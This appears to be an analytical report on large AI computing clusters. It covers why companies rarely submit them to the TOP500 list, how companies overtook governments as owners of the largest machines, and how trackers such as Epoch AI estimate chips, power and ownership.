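A listed machine with the same chips gives a fair idea of what a missing cluster would have scored. Microsoft's Eagle, which runs on H100s, entered the list in third place in November 2023 with 561.2 petaflop/s. The list gives its size as 2,073,600 cores rather than as a number of chips. According to The Next Platform, such totals count both CPU cores and the GPUs' streaming multiprocessors, which are blocks of arithmetic circuits. An H100 has 132 of these blocks.

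Each of Eagle's servers has two 48-core CPUs and eight H100s, with each H100 counted as 132 cores, so a server counts as 96 + 8 × 132 = 1,152 cores. Dividing Eagle's total core count by 1,152 gives 1,800 servers, or 14,400 H100s. Lockwood gives the same two figures in an online note on Eagle. Each H100 contributed about 39 teraflop/s to Eagle's score.

The same calculation works for Nvidia's Eos supercomputer and Germany's JUPITER Booster. Eos's core count appears in Wikiwand's *List of the top supercomputers in the United States*. Each of JUPITER's GH200 chips combines a 72-core CPU with a GPU from the same generation as the H100.

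| Machine | Listed cores | Servers | GPUs | HPL score (petaflop/s) | Teraflop/s per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eos | 485,888 | 416 | 3,328 | 121.4 | 36.5 |
| Eagle | 2,073,600 | 1,800 | 14,400 | 561.2 | 39.0 |
| JUPITER Booster | 4,801,344 | 5,884 | 23,536 | 1,000.2 | 42.5 |

The larger machines performed slightly better per GPU, so there is no sign that size alone slows the GPUs down, at least in machines with up to about 24,000 of them.

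Colossus, a cluster the AI company xAI built in Tennessee, had 200,000 chips in March 2025. Pilz and colleagues think 150,000 were H100s and 50,000 were H200s. If each chip performed as well as those in Eagle, Colossus would score about 7.8 exaflop/s, more than four times El Capitan's 1.8.

This estimate assumes that an H200 runs HPL as fast as an H100 (its main advantage is more memory), that all the chips could work on one problem, and that each would be as fast as in Eagle. The network would probably slow a run fourteen times the size of Eagle's somewhat. But Colossus would have to lose 77 percent of its estimated speed to fall to El Capitan's level, so it would almost certainly have ranked first. About 46,000 H100s running at Eagle's rate would match El Capitan.

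Estimates based on theoretical peak speeds are higher than those based on measured speeds. *Colossus versus El Capitan*, on John D. Cook's blog, multiplies 100,000 H100s by a peak of 60 teraflop/s each to get 6 exaflop/s for an earlier version of Colossus. The per-chip speed measured on Eagle would give 3.9 exaflop/s.

### What a run would cost

A full HPL run takes longer on a bigger machine because there is more memory to fill. With fourteen times as many chips, the matrix can have fourteen times as many entries, which means about 3.7 times as many equations and 52 times as much arithmetic. Spread across fourteen times as many chips, that arithmetic takes about 3.7 times as long. A full run took 33 minutes on Eagle and would take about two hours on Colossus.

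Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware in Colossus cost $7 billion. If xAI spreads that cost over four years, the whole machine costs about $200,000 an hour. A two-hour benchmark run would then cost about $400,000, which xAI could easily afford.

Preparing for a benchmark run takes much longer than the run. In ITPro's *Is the Top500 meaningless?*, the chief technology officer of an American national laboratory recalls rebuilding a new machine during the day and testing it all night, until a run passed one exaflop/s at about six in the morning. Oak Ridge expected its 2013 rerun on Titan to take a week. On the same basis, a week of Colossus would cost about $34 million, excluding the cost of the engineers.

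Companies may find it harder to spare engineers than chips for running HPL, the TOP500 benchmark. Lockwood, who worked at Microsoft from 2022 to 2025, writes in *Lessons learned from three years in cloud supercomputing* (2025) that an hour spent on a scientific customer was usually an hour not spent on a much more profitable AI customer. One AI company paid roughly as much for a year's use of a cloud cluster as the Department of Energy had paid for a similar machine with three years of maintenance. Microsoft's chief executive said that the company was turning away customers who only wanted to rent GPU clusters, because it could earn better revenue from the same chips by selling AI services. The headline of Stokel-Walker's *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (2026) calls running HPL on private clusters "a distraction".

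Still, cost can't be the whole explanation, because an owner can test part of a cluster. Eagle's run used 14,400 chips for about half an hour, which is very little time for a company that trains large models for months. Cloud companies also take thousands of chips out of service for other benchmarks when they expect the result to help sales.

### Customers don't ask for it

In June 2026 Microsoft ran an MLPerf training test on 8,192 Nvidia GB200 chips in 128 racks. The chips trained a version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model, to the required quality in just over seven minutes, as *Azure Sets a New Performance Record for LLM Training Benchmark* (azinheidarshenas, 2026) reports. A company choosing where to train its own language model would learn much more from that result than from a 64-bit HPL score.

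National laboratories could use a high TOP500 rank to persuade politicians. Lockwood argues in *HPC In An AI World* that this no longer works well, because politicians now understand "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" or "gigawatts", which can be quoted without running a benchmark. Investors presumably understand these figures too. xAI got plenty of attention for the size of Colossus without submitting it to the list.

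### Secrecy

Rivals could work out how many chips a company has from its TOP500 entry, as the calculation for Eagle shows. There is little direct evidence that companies stay off the list for this reason. An anonymous commenter in NHacker Next's *AMD now has more compute on the top 500 than Nvidia*, who claims to have worked on AI infrastructure, says that the big companies see no reason to submit and that some want to hide the size of their clusters. The second claim fits poorly with how often companies announce their chip counts.

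A company that wants to keep the full size of its cluster secret can submit a result for part of it, so secrecy is a weak reason to submit nothing. Microsoft took third place with Eagle and has never disclosed the full size of the machine Eagle belongs to. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's Azure cloud, said only that the 14,400 H100s were "just a fraction" of its eventual scale, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft deploying equivalent of five 561 petaflops supercomputers every month*.

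### Chips with less 64-bit arithmetic

Nvidia has been cutting back the 64-bit (FP64) hardware in its AI chips. The specified FP64 peak is 67 teraflop/s for the H100, about 37 for the B200 and little more than 1 for the B300, while low-precision speed has increased. Most of Nvidia's customers train or run neural networks, and the FP64 circuits took up chip space for a capability they didn't need.

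Lockwood describes the B200's FP64 speed as similar to that of the previous generation, whereas Dongarra and Luszczek call Blackwell chips slower. Both can be right because the H100 has two peak FP64 speeds, about 34 teraflop/s with its ordinary circuits and 67 with its matrix circuits. The B200 roughly matches the lower speed but not the higher one, and HPL benefits from the higher one because it is nearly all matrix multiplication.

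The mismatch is extreme for the B300. A cluster of 100,000 B300s would count as 250,000 H100-equivalents, more than Colossus had in early 2025, but its FP64 peak would be only about 125 petaflop/s. ServerNews reports that 27 machines on the November 2026 list scored at least 100 petaflop/s. The cluster would therefore probably rank no higher than 25th, behind university and weather machines that cost a small fraction as much.

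Software could recover some of the lost speed. A device that can only multiply single digits can still work out 27 × 34 by splitting the numbers and adding up 20 × 30, 20 × 4, 7 × 30 and 7 × 4. The Ozaki scheme similarly splits 64-bit numbers into low-precision pieces, multiplies the pieces on the fast circuits and adds up the results. Lockwood writes that it can match the accuracy of FP64 hardware and run much faster, but the TOP500's rules don't allow it in HPL.

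That rule may change. In November 2025 the list's compilers announced that they would hand it over to a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, though they will stay on the steering committee. If the new managers accept emulated FP64, clusters of B300s could get respectable scores, but their owners would still need a reason to submit them.

### One job on a shared fleet

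HPL needs every server in the run to work on the same problem without interruption. In a cloud, different customers use different servers, and staff try never to stop them all at once. Lockwood recalls in *How has life after leaving the Labs been going?* (2024) that some cloud teams struggled to understand why anyone would want to reboot a whole cluster, since in an ordinary cloud that "would be a massive outage".

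Hardware failures are another problem at this size. Supercomputer programs are usually written so that one failed server ends the whole job. If each of Colossus's 25,000 eight-chip servers failed once every three years, a server would fail somewhere in the cluster about once an hour, and a two-hour run would have roughly a one-in-seven chance of finishing. A company training a model has the same failures, but it saves its progress regularly and resumes from the last copy. According to Lockwood, JUPITER's run lasted two hours and seven minutes and used all 5,884 of its servers. Lockwood thinks real applications are unlikely to do the same because large machines nearly always have some servers out of order.

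A tester could leave a margin by using only some of the servers. The 46,000 H100s needed to match El Capitan would fit in about 5,800 servers, slightly fewer than JUPITER used. A run large enough for first place was therefore practical for training clusters, even though a run on all their servers may not be.

The technical obstacle is more serious for fleets of chips that answer users' requests, work that Lockwood says is overtaking training as the main use of GPUs. A model can answer requests on a small group of chips, so these fleets don't need a fast network connecting all their chips. An HPL score for a whole fleet would mostly reflect the lack of such a network.

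### The owners who did submit

Eagle shows what a company can gain from the list. Microsoft was trying to win over scientific customers who did pay attention to HPL. It built Eagle from the same virtual machines it sells to Azure customers, connected by one InfiniBand network. *SC'23 Recap* (Lockwood, 2023), written while Lockwood worked for Microsoft, reports that a Microsoft speaker at the conference where the list came out stressed that Eagle was not a one-off stunt machine. ServeTheHome's *Microsoft Azure Eagle is a Paradigm Shifting Cloud Supercomputer* (2023) made the same point, telling readers that the coolest part was "you can use it". TechPowerUp reported that Eagle's rank was the highest a cloud system had ever achieved. Two years earlier, another Azure machine had been the first cloud system in the top ten.

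Having demonstrated its capability with Eagle, Microsoft had little reason to do so again on the TOP500. In May 2024 Russinovich said that the company was adding the equivalent of five Eagles every month, or about 72,000 H100s. Eagle's listed performance has stayed at 561.2 petaflop/s since then.

Nvidia had a similar motive for submitting Eos. The machine's full name on the list is "Eos NVIDIA DGX SuperPOD", which advertises the DGX SuperPOD, a cluster design that Nvidia sells. SoftBank's CHIE-4 was the largest newcomer in November 2025, when it ranked 17th. The company's reasons for submitting it are less clear, but perhaps it wanted to show Japanese customers that it could run a large cluster well.

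Government owners submit their AI machines to the TOP500 more reliably than other owners do. Lux, an AI cluster at Oak Ridge with AMD chips, entered the list at 14th in November 2026. *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) describes it as the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal between AMD and the Department of Energy. The department's laboratories have staff who know how to tune HPL, and they have to justify their spending to taxpayers.

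This habit may not survive the next generation of national AI machines. The Department of Energy plans a cluster of 100,000 GPUs called Solstice at Argonne National Laboratory, in partnership with Oracle and Nvidia, and European officials want "AI gigafactories" of similar size, also with private partners. Lockwood suspects that cloud companies will own and run some of these machines and give the laboratories a share of the capacity. If so, companies will again decide whether running HPL is worth the trouble.

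### The fewest newcomers ever

The November 2026 list had only 27 new systems, which TOP500 called the lowest number ever "by a wide margin". The combined speed of all 500 machines rose 4.4 percent in six months, to 19.57 exaflop/s. In the previous six months it had risen 25 percent, from 14.99 to 18.74 exaflop/s, according to TOP500, but LineShine alone accounted for well over half of that increase.

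The TOP500 organisers linked the list's low turnover to AI. They believe growth has moved to "AI factories", and away from capability systems, which work on one huge problem, towards capacity systems, which handle many jobs at once. 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, quotes this from the American trade publication Network World. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, made the point more bluntly in a headline about AI data centres that "soak up new hardware".

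AI companies seem to get the best chips first. Lockwood found that Blackwell chips had been shipping in volume for most of a year before they began to appear on the TOP500 in November 2025, and then only in eight-chip servers, not in the 72-chip racks that hyperscalers were buying. He attributes this to scientific centres coming second in the queue for chips. A year later, the largest newcomer, HANGANG in South Korea, still used GH200s, from the generation before Blackwell. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because slow public procurement could also explain why a new machine has old chips.

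The timing fits this explanation less well. In HPCwire's *ISC 2024 Takeaways* (2024), Strohmaier dated the slowdown in performance growth to 2017, five years before ChatGPT set off the rush for AI chips. In 2025 he said of the slower growth that "we don't have proof of what is actually the reason for that".

The number of new systems on the list had also fallen before 2026. ServeTheHome counted 153 in November 2018, and there were 45 in both November 2023 and November 2025. Most of the decline therefore happened while Chinese manufacturers were phasing out bulk entries of commercial servers. AI demand more likely explains the later drop from 45 to 27, but that drop happened in a single year, and The Next Platform points out that large scientific machines arrive in waves that follow funding.

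A chip shortage is also an unlikely explanation because it takes so little hardware to get onto the list. The slowest machine in November 2026 scored 2.857 petaflop/s. At Eagle's performance per GPU, 73 H100s in ten servers would match it. Epoch AI estimated that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of the year, so thousands of clusters must be big enough to qualify. If the owners of even a few hundred had submitted results, the November 2026 list would have set a record for new entries.

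AI demand may well have delayed some of the large scientific machines that would have entered near the top of the list. Further down, there are few new entries mainly because the organizations that now buy most of the hardware don't submit their systems.

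## When did companies overtake governments as owners of the largest machines?

Companies probably owned more than half of the world's AI computing by 2020, and quite possibly before 2019, but the largest known machine belonged to a government until late 2023 or early 2024. On the TOP500 list, government machines still hold the first five places. The highest-ranked company machines, Microsoft's Eagle and two owned by Eni, are sixth to eighth.

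### From Summit to Colossus

Most of the evidence comes from a dataset that Pilz and colleagues described in April 2025. They classed a machine as private if a company owned it and as public if a government or university did. A third category covered shared ownership and private projects that got more than a quarter of their funding from a government. The private share of total 16-bit performance rose from less than 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in March 2025, while the public share fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent.

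The largest machine in the dataset changed hands as follows. Summit also led in June 2020, and Frontier in June 2023.

| Date | Machine | Owner | AI chips | 16-bit peak (exaflop/s) | Power (megawatts) | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jun 2019 | Summit | US government | 27,648 | 3.46 | 13 | $200 million |
| Jun 2021 | OceanLight | Chinese government | 108,000 | 5.95 | unknown | unknown |
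| Jun 2022 | Frontier | US government | 38,000 | 14.4 | 40 | $600 million |
| Jun 2024 | GenAI 2024a | Meta | 24,576 | 24.3 | 40 | $900 million |
| Mar 2025 | Colossus | xAI | 200,000 | 198 | 300 | $7 billion |

Summit used Nvidia V100 chips, each with a 16-bit peak of about 125 teraflop/s, for a total of 3.46 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Colossus used H100s and H200s, each with a peak of about 990 teraflop/s, for a total of 1.98 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Colossus was 57 times as fast as Summit because it had about seven times as many chips and each was about eight times as fast. A footnote in the paper gives Summit's speed as 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is ten times too high, but the paper's table has the correct figure.

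Pilz and colleagues also estimated that, since 2019, the speed of the leading machines had grown 2.7-fold a year for companies and 1.9-fold a year for the public sector. At those rates, company machines would become almost 390 times as fast over six years, and public ones 47 times as fast. If the two sectors had grown at the same rate, a gap this wide would appear by chance only about 2 percent of the time.

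The record for public machines grew more slowly than the 1.9-fold annual rate. El Capitan, the largest public machine in the dataset, has a 16-bit speed of about 4.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, 22 percent of Colossus's. It is less than 13 times as fast as Summit, which amounts to about 1.5-fold growth a year.

The gap is about as wide at 64-bit precision, since Colossus would probably have scored more than four times as high as El Capitan on HPL.

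### What the machines cost and how much power they need

El Capitan cost about $600 million and Colossus an estimated $7 billion, so Colossus was 4.5 times as fast for nearly twelve times the money. The Colossus estimate is based on chip prices, and Pilz and colleagues think such estimates are usually right only to within a factor of three. But even if Colossus cost a third of the estimate, xAI would have got only slightly more speed per dollar than the Department of Energy did.

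National laboratories tend to pay less than companies for each chip, but governments fell behind because they spent far less in total. Pilz and colleagues cite reports that Oak Ridge got nearly half off the price of Summit's GPUs, and that companies have typically paid 1.5 to 2 times as much as the laboratories.

Measured on the same basis, El Capitan needs an estimated sixth of the power of Colossus. Its HPL score and efficiency imply that it drew about 30 megawatts during its benchmark run, a tenth of the figure for Colossus, but the Colossus figure is an estimate of peak demand and includes cooling. To make TOP500 figures comparable, Pilz and colleagues multiply them by 1.5, because peak demand is higher than the average during a run, and then by about 1.1 for cooling and other overheads. This brings El Capitan to about 50 megawatts.

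### The record sites since 2024

Epoch AI has tracked the largest AI site by computing capacity since August 2024. Up to June 2026, the record changed as follows.

| Date | Site | Owner | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2024 | Papillion | Google | 80,000 |
| Sep 2024 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 100,000 |
| Feb 2025 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 200,000 |
| Jun 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 |
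| Oct 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| Dec 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 |
| Feb 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 490,000 |
| Mar 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |

Colossus 1 is xAI's original Colossus, which Epoch AI now lists under SpaceXAI. American companies have held the record throughout. The record has doubled about every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year, faster than the 2.7-fold rate for company machines in the earlier data. Pilz and colleagues projected from the earlier trend that the leading machine would have about 500,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026, but Prometheus had 760,000 by the end of May. Part of the difference may arise because Epoch AI counts whole sites, which can contain more than one cluster.

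The record for power has grown more slowly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that it has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Computing capacity can grow faster than power because each new generation of chips does more calculations per watt.

Epoch AI's pages differ on which site is now the largest. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle first by power, with 1,037 megawatts, and Colossus 2 second, with 946. By the end of the month, it had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts and left New Carlisle's unchanged, so the first page was probably out of date. On the newer figures, Colossus 2 leads in both power and computing capacity.

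| Site | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Prometheus | 676 | 770,000 | 1,139 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769,000 | 1,209 |

New Carlisle is second in power but third in computing capacity, behind Abilene, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses. New Carlisle gets about a third less computing from each megawatt than the others do, probably because Amazon fills its sites with its own Trainium chips.

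The lead in power is also within the margin of error. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and its estimate for Colossus 2 is only 1.2 times its estimate for New Carlisle.

Megawatt figures disagree partly because some count only the computing hardware, known as IT power, while others count total facility power, which also includes cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI originally gave total facility power. For companies such as Amazon, Epoch AI usually adds 20 percent to IT power to get the total, which would be 1,244 megawatts for New Carlisle. Comparing that total with Colossus 2's IT power would make the two sites look the same size.

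Forecasts for individual sites have been less reliable than the overall trend. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected Prometheus to reach a million H100-equivalents at the start of October, but it had only 770,000 at the end of November. Abilene was due to reach a million on November 1 and had reached it by the end of the month.

At 16-bit precision, El Capitan is about as fast as 44,000 H100s. It had 22 percent of the computing power of the largest company-owned machine in March 2025, and 3 percent of the computing power of the largest company-owned site by November 2026.

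### How certain are the dates?

The date when a company first owned the largest machine depends partly on the size of Microsoft's Eagle in November 2023. Microsoft used 14,400 H100s for Eagle's HPL run that month, about 1 percent fewer than the 14,566 needed to match Frontier's 16-bit peak, and said the machine would grow much larger. If Microsoft had already installed two dozen more eight-chip servers, a company had taken the lead by then. Otherwise, Meta's cluster of 24,576 H100s took it by June 2024.

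Measured by 64-bit performance, companies took the lead slightly later. If each of its chips had run as fast as Eagle's, Meta's cluster would have scored about 0.96 exaflop/s on HPL, less than Frontier's 1.21. The first 100,000 chips of Colossus would easily have beaten Frontier in September 2024. The choice of precision therefore changes the date by less than a year.

Machines missing from the data could change this date more. Google's Papillion site had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, more than three times as many as the Meta cluster that was the largest in the earlier dataset two months before. Epoch AI's series begins with Papillion, so the site may have been that large for some time. It may also contain several clusters, none larger than Meta's. Google uses its TPUs mainly in its own data centres and publishes little about them, so it could have overtaken Frontier, or even Summit,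 without outsiders noticing.

Pilz and colleagues have a similar problem with the years before 2019. They found several machines from 2017 and 2018 that were much larger than the later trend would suggest, but couldn't tell whether these were the largest of their time or whether larger ones were missing from the data. Most were for scientific research, and the owners of such machines like to publicise them.

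It is even less certain when companies overtook governments in total capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the combined computing power of private clusters has grown 2.7-fold a year since 2019, compared with 1.8-fold for public ones. If companies had 40 units in 2019 and governments had 60, they would have drawn level at 108 units each in about 2020. The actual shares probably changed less smoothly, because a single machine as large as OceanLight or Frontier could push the public share back up.

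But the starting shares are doubtful, because governments publicise their machines more than companies do. If the dataset included every public machine in 2019 but only two thirds of private capacity, the 40 units of private capacity it recorded would really have been 60, and companies would already have had half the total. Coverage of companies was probably much worse than that, because the whole dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of AI computing capacity. Companies may well have been ahead in total capacity before the data begin.

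The largest single machine may also matter less in the future. Google reportedly trained Gemini 1.0 across several clusters, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. Pilz and colleagues expect this to become more common as companies struggle to get enough power at one site. They suggest that a company's total capacity could then be a better measure than its largest cluster.

### Why companies pulled ahead

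Pilz and colleagues attribute the change mainly to investment. In 2019 the largest AI machines were government supercomputers such as Summit, which scientists in many fields shared. In the early 2020s, products such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and GitHub's programming assistant Copilot showed that large models could make money. Investors paid for bigger clusters, which companies used to train better models, and those models attracted more users and investment.

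This explains the growth of the largest machines better than who had the most capacity overall. If companies had half the total capacity by 2020, they reached that share before chatbots had many users. Recommender systems, which choose what people see on shopping sites and social networks, were already a large commercial use of AI.

A large technology company may build dozens of machines to run its products, because serving users takes a lot of hardware. A government usually builds only a few, for research. The five largest hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

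Training alone doesn't explain the size of the largest clusters. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025 the largest company machines were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest known training runs required. That comparison leaves out the experiments that precede a final run, and a company may also use part of a cluster to answer users' requests.

Government budgets grew much more slowly than corporate spending. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, enough to pay for more than 130 machines like El Capitan. A government could have matched the $7 billion cost of Colossus if it had considered the machine important enough, but it would have been much harder to keep up with several companies that were each spending tens of billions a year.

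### What governments can no longer see

When the largest machines were at national laboratories, the governments that owned them knew how many chips the machines had and who used them. Governments now often have to rely on company announcements or outside estimates. Pilz and colleagues warn that governments increasingly lack data on the AI infrastructure in their own countries, which makes it harder to plan policy or compare themselves with others.

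In April 2025, specialists who had spent months collecting public data named Meta's cluster as the leader in June 2024. Only later did Epoch AI publish a much higher figure for Google's Papillion site. Government officials may have known more, since they can ask companies for information or require them to report it, but they would have had the figures automatically if the government had owned the site.

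A site's size is easier to find out than its use. Epoch AI estimates size from satellite images, building permits and cooling equipment, none of which shows what the chips are used for. It lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, though a rival AI company owns the site, and it lists no user for the Papillion site.

Governments may also know less about what the newest models can do. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that academic institutions produced about 65 percent of large-scale machine learning models in 2012 and only 10 percent in 2023. Companies are often less open about their research than universities, and few university researchers can afford the computing to check companies' claims.

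### Renting and sharing

An organisation can work on the largest machines without owning them, as Anthropic's use of Amazon's New Carlisle site and of Colossus 1 shows. Governments can also rent them, but they then depend on a company's prices and spare capacity.

The United States is trying both renting and sharing under the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science that President Trump assigned to the Department of Energy in November 2025. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, reports that the programme had more than $5 billion in federal commitments by July 2026 and a consortium of over 340 members, including 157 companies.

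Microsoft offered the programme's researchers $40 million in cloud computing and AI credits over three years. Burt calls this "a mere drop in the bucket". The hardware in Colossus would cost roughly $200,000 an hour to use, so $40 million would cover about eight days. That could still be a substantial grant for a few research groups, but it would not replace a national machine.

AMD and the Department of Energy are both investing in Lux, the AI cluster that entered the TOP500 at 14th in November 2026, and the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility runs it. Lux has just over 4,000 AMD chips and scored 220.79 petaflop/s on HPL. Half of its 3.5 million node-hours a year (one node-hour is one server running for an hour) go to the Genesis Mission. The other half go to paying users, including AMD, which will use some of the time for development and testing and offer some to new partners.

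Under this arrangement, the laboratory gets a new machine without paying for all of it, and its staff can see how many chips the machine has and who uses them. But the machine is small by commercial standards. Its 8-bit peak of 20 exaflop/s equals that of about 10,000 H100s and is less than 1 percent of Colossus 2's. Only half of the machine's time is reserved for the programme.

Discovery, a larger sister system to Lux, is due in 2028, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE’s newest AI supercomputers*.

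The US Department of Energy's biggest planned AI machine is Solstice, with 100,000 Blackwell chips. It would have the computing power of about 250,000 H100s, roughly a sixth of Colossus 2's capacity in November 2026. Argonne is also getting a smaller system, Equinox, which Verdict reported was due in the first half of 2026.

Under the agreement described in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025), the partnership was to start supplying researchers with AI computing immediately, while work on the two systems continued. This gives scientists modern chips sooner, but their work may come to depend on the companies' capacity before the public machines are ready.

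The weapons laboratories are still getting dedicated machines. The Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) describes two new systems for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build with Nvidia chips.

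## How do today's trackers count AI chips and clusters?

Outside researchers estimate AI computing in three main ways. They list clusters from public reports, work out from sales figures who owns the chips, or inspect data centres in satellite images. Epoch AI publishes data from all three. It estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI computing and China has between 5 and 15 percent. Owners don't have to submit anything, so these datasets include many machines that the TOP500 lacks. But nobody runs a test program on the machines, and some of the figures are rough.

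### Listing clusters from public reports

GPU Clusters, the oldest of the three datasets, began with Pilz and colleagues' paper. The researchers ran automated Google searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", covering 2019 to 2025, and used the language model GPT-4o to pick out clusters mentioned in the resulting articles. They added machines from the TOP500, MLPerf results and marketplaces for rented GPUs. They then searched by hand for details of each cluster's chips, owner, location and starting date, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025).

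A cluster built by the end of 2024 qualifies if it had at least 1 percent of the speed of the largest known cluster when it started running. At the end of 2024, the largest had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, so the threshold was 1,000. Epoch AI has kept that threshold for everything built since, while the TOP500's still rises with the technology. The largest site now has nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents, so a new cluster can qualify with less than 0.1 percent of that.

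The formula is simple:

speed = number of chips × peak speed per chip

A chip's peak performance is the highest it reaches in any 32-, 16- or 8-bit format. Most of the error comes from the inputs. For example, if a company has announced a cluster's power in megawatts but not which chips it uses, the compilers guess the most likely chip and mark the entry as less certain.

Adding up the entries can also overstate computing power. An upgrade that makes a cluster more than 20 percent faster gets a new entry, so the same chips can appear twice, and the dataset includes unbuilt clusters. TRG Datacenters' *The World’s Top AI Superpowers in 2025* (2025) used 746 clusters from the dataset and put the United States total at 39.7 million H100-equivalents. That is more than twice the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives for the whole world. The ranking probably included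 planned sites.

The biggest weakness of Pilz and colleagues' dataset is that it contains only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power, as of early 2025. Coverage is best for machines that people write about, and the dataset includes about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs. It covers 43 percent of Meta's capacity, 20 percent of Microsoft's, 10 percent of Amazon's and none of Apple's. It includes between 20 and 37 percent of all H100s, but less than 4 percent of Google's TPUs and about 2 percent of the chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China.

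The public version of Epoch AI's dataset hides the names of Chinese clusters and rounds their figures to one significant digit, so a cluster of 14,000 chips appears as 10,000 and one of 16,000 as 20,000. Epoch AI did this after reports that Chinese owners were publishing less because American think tanks were writing about them. The precaution may encourage owners to keep publishing, but outsiders can't check a Chinese entry unless Epoch AI gives them the full data.

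### From chip sales to owners

AI Chip Owners starts from the world's supply of AI chips and divides it among the buyers, because a company can avoid disclosing a cluster more easily than its supplier can avoid disclosing revenue. The supply figures come from a companion dataset, which tracks the main AI chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, according to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025).

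To count chips from Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, trackers first divide its revenue by an average price. Prices are rarely public, but one reported order of 400,000 GB200s for about $15 billion works out to about $37,500 each. If the true average price were 20 percent lower than the estimate, the same revenue would mean 25 percent more chips.

The second step is to estimate each customer's share. Nvidia has said several times that large cloud companies account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI combines these statements with analysts' estimates for individual companies, then compares the result with what the companies spend on buildings and equipment.

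The estimates for Meta show how much judgement this takes. Analysts put Meta at about 9.5 percent of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. Data centres brought in 88 percent of that revenue, so Meta's share of data-centre sales was about 11 percent. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia would have received a shrinking part of Meta's spending during an AI boom. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised the share to about 13 percent. Meta had planned to buy 340,000 chips of the H100's generation in 2024, which would be 12.5 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of sales. The research firm Omdia put Meta's purchases at 224,000, or about 8 percent of the same total.

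Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are easier to attribute because Epoch AI assigns them to the companies that designed them. It assigns all of Huawei's chips to Chinese customers.

Using this method, Epoch AI found that the five largest hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, and almost 4 million of those were in TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The list of clusters had missed nearly all of these TPUs.

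Sales figures include chips whose data centers are not ready. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* cautions that delivered chips may take more time to come online. The totals are also cumulative, so they presumably include some chips that have failed or been retired. They do not show which country the chips are in.

### From cooling towers to chips

The third dataset, AI Data Centers, covers location directly. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and AI data centres produce so much heat that their cooling equipment usually has to stand outside, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's staff find sites through news reports, company announcements and databases, and sometimes come across one while looking for another. They look for rows of large fans, backup generators and an electrical substation in satellite images. Local permits also help because American operators normally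 need an air-quality permit for diesel generators, and the application often gives the number and size of the generators.

The calculation has three steps:

1. IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead
2. Number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × equipment overhead)
3. H100-equivalents = number of chips × 8-bit peak per chip / 1,979 teraflop/s

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The equipment overhead allows for everything else that runs on IT power, such as CPUs and network switches. This equipment overhead is 1.74 for one of Nvidia's current designs, so a chip rated at 1,000 watts would need 1,740 watts.

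One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI has compared the dimensions and capacities of hundreds of cooling products, and it used the relationship between the two to estimate that the towers could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. A permit gives their capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

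Few estimates are that close. Equipment of the same size can have half or twice the predicted capacity, depending on how the operator runs it. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's estimate was between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. This is encouraging, but Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit some of these figures, so the comparison isn't a fully independent test.

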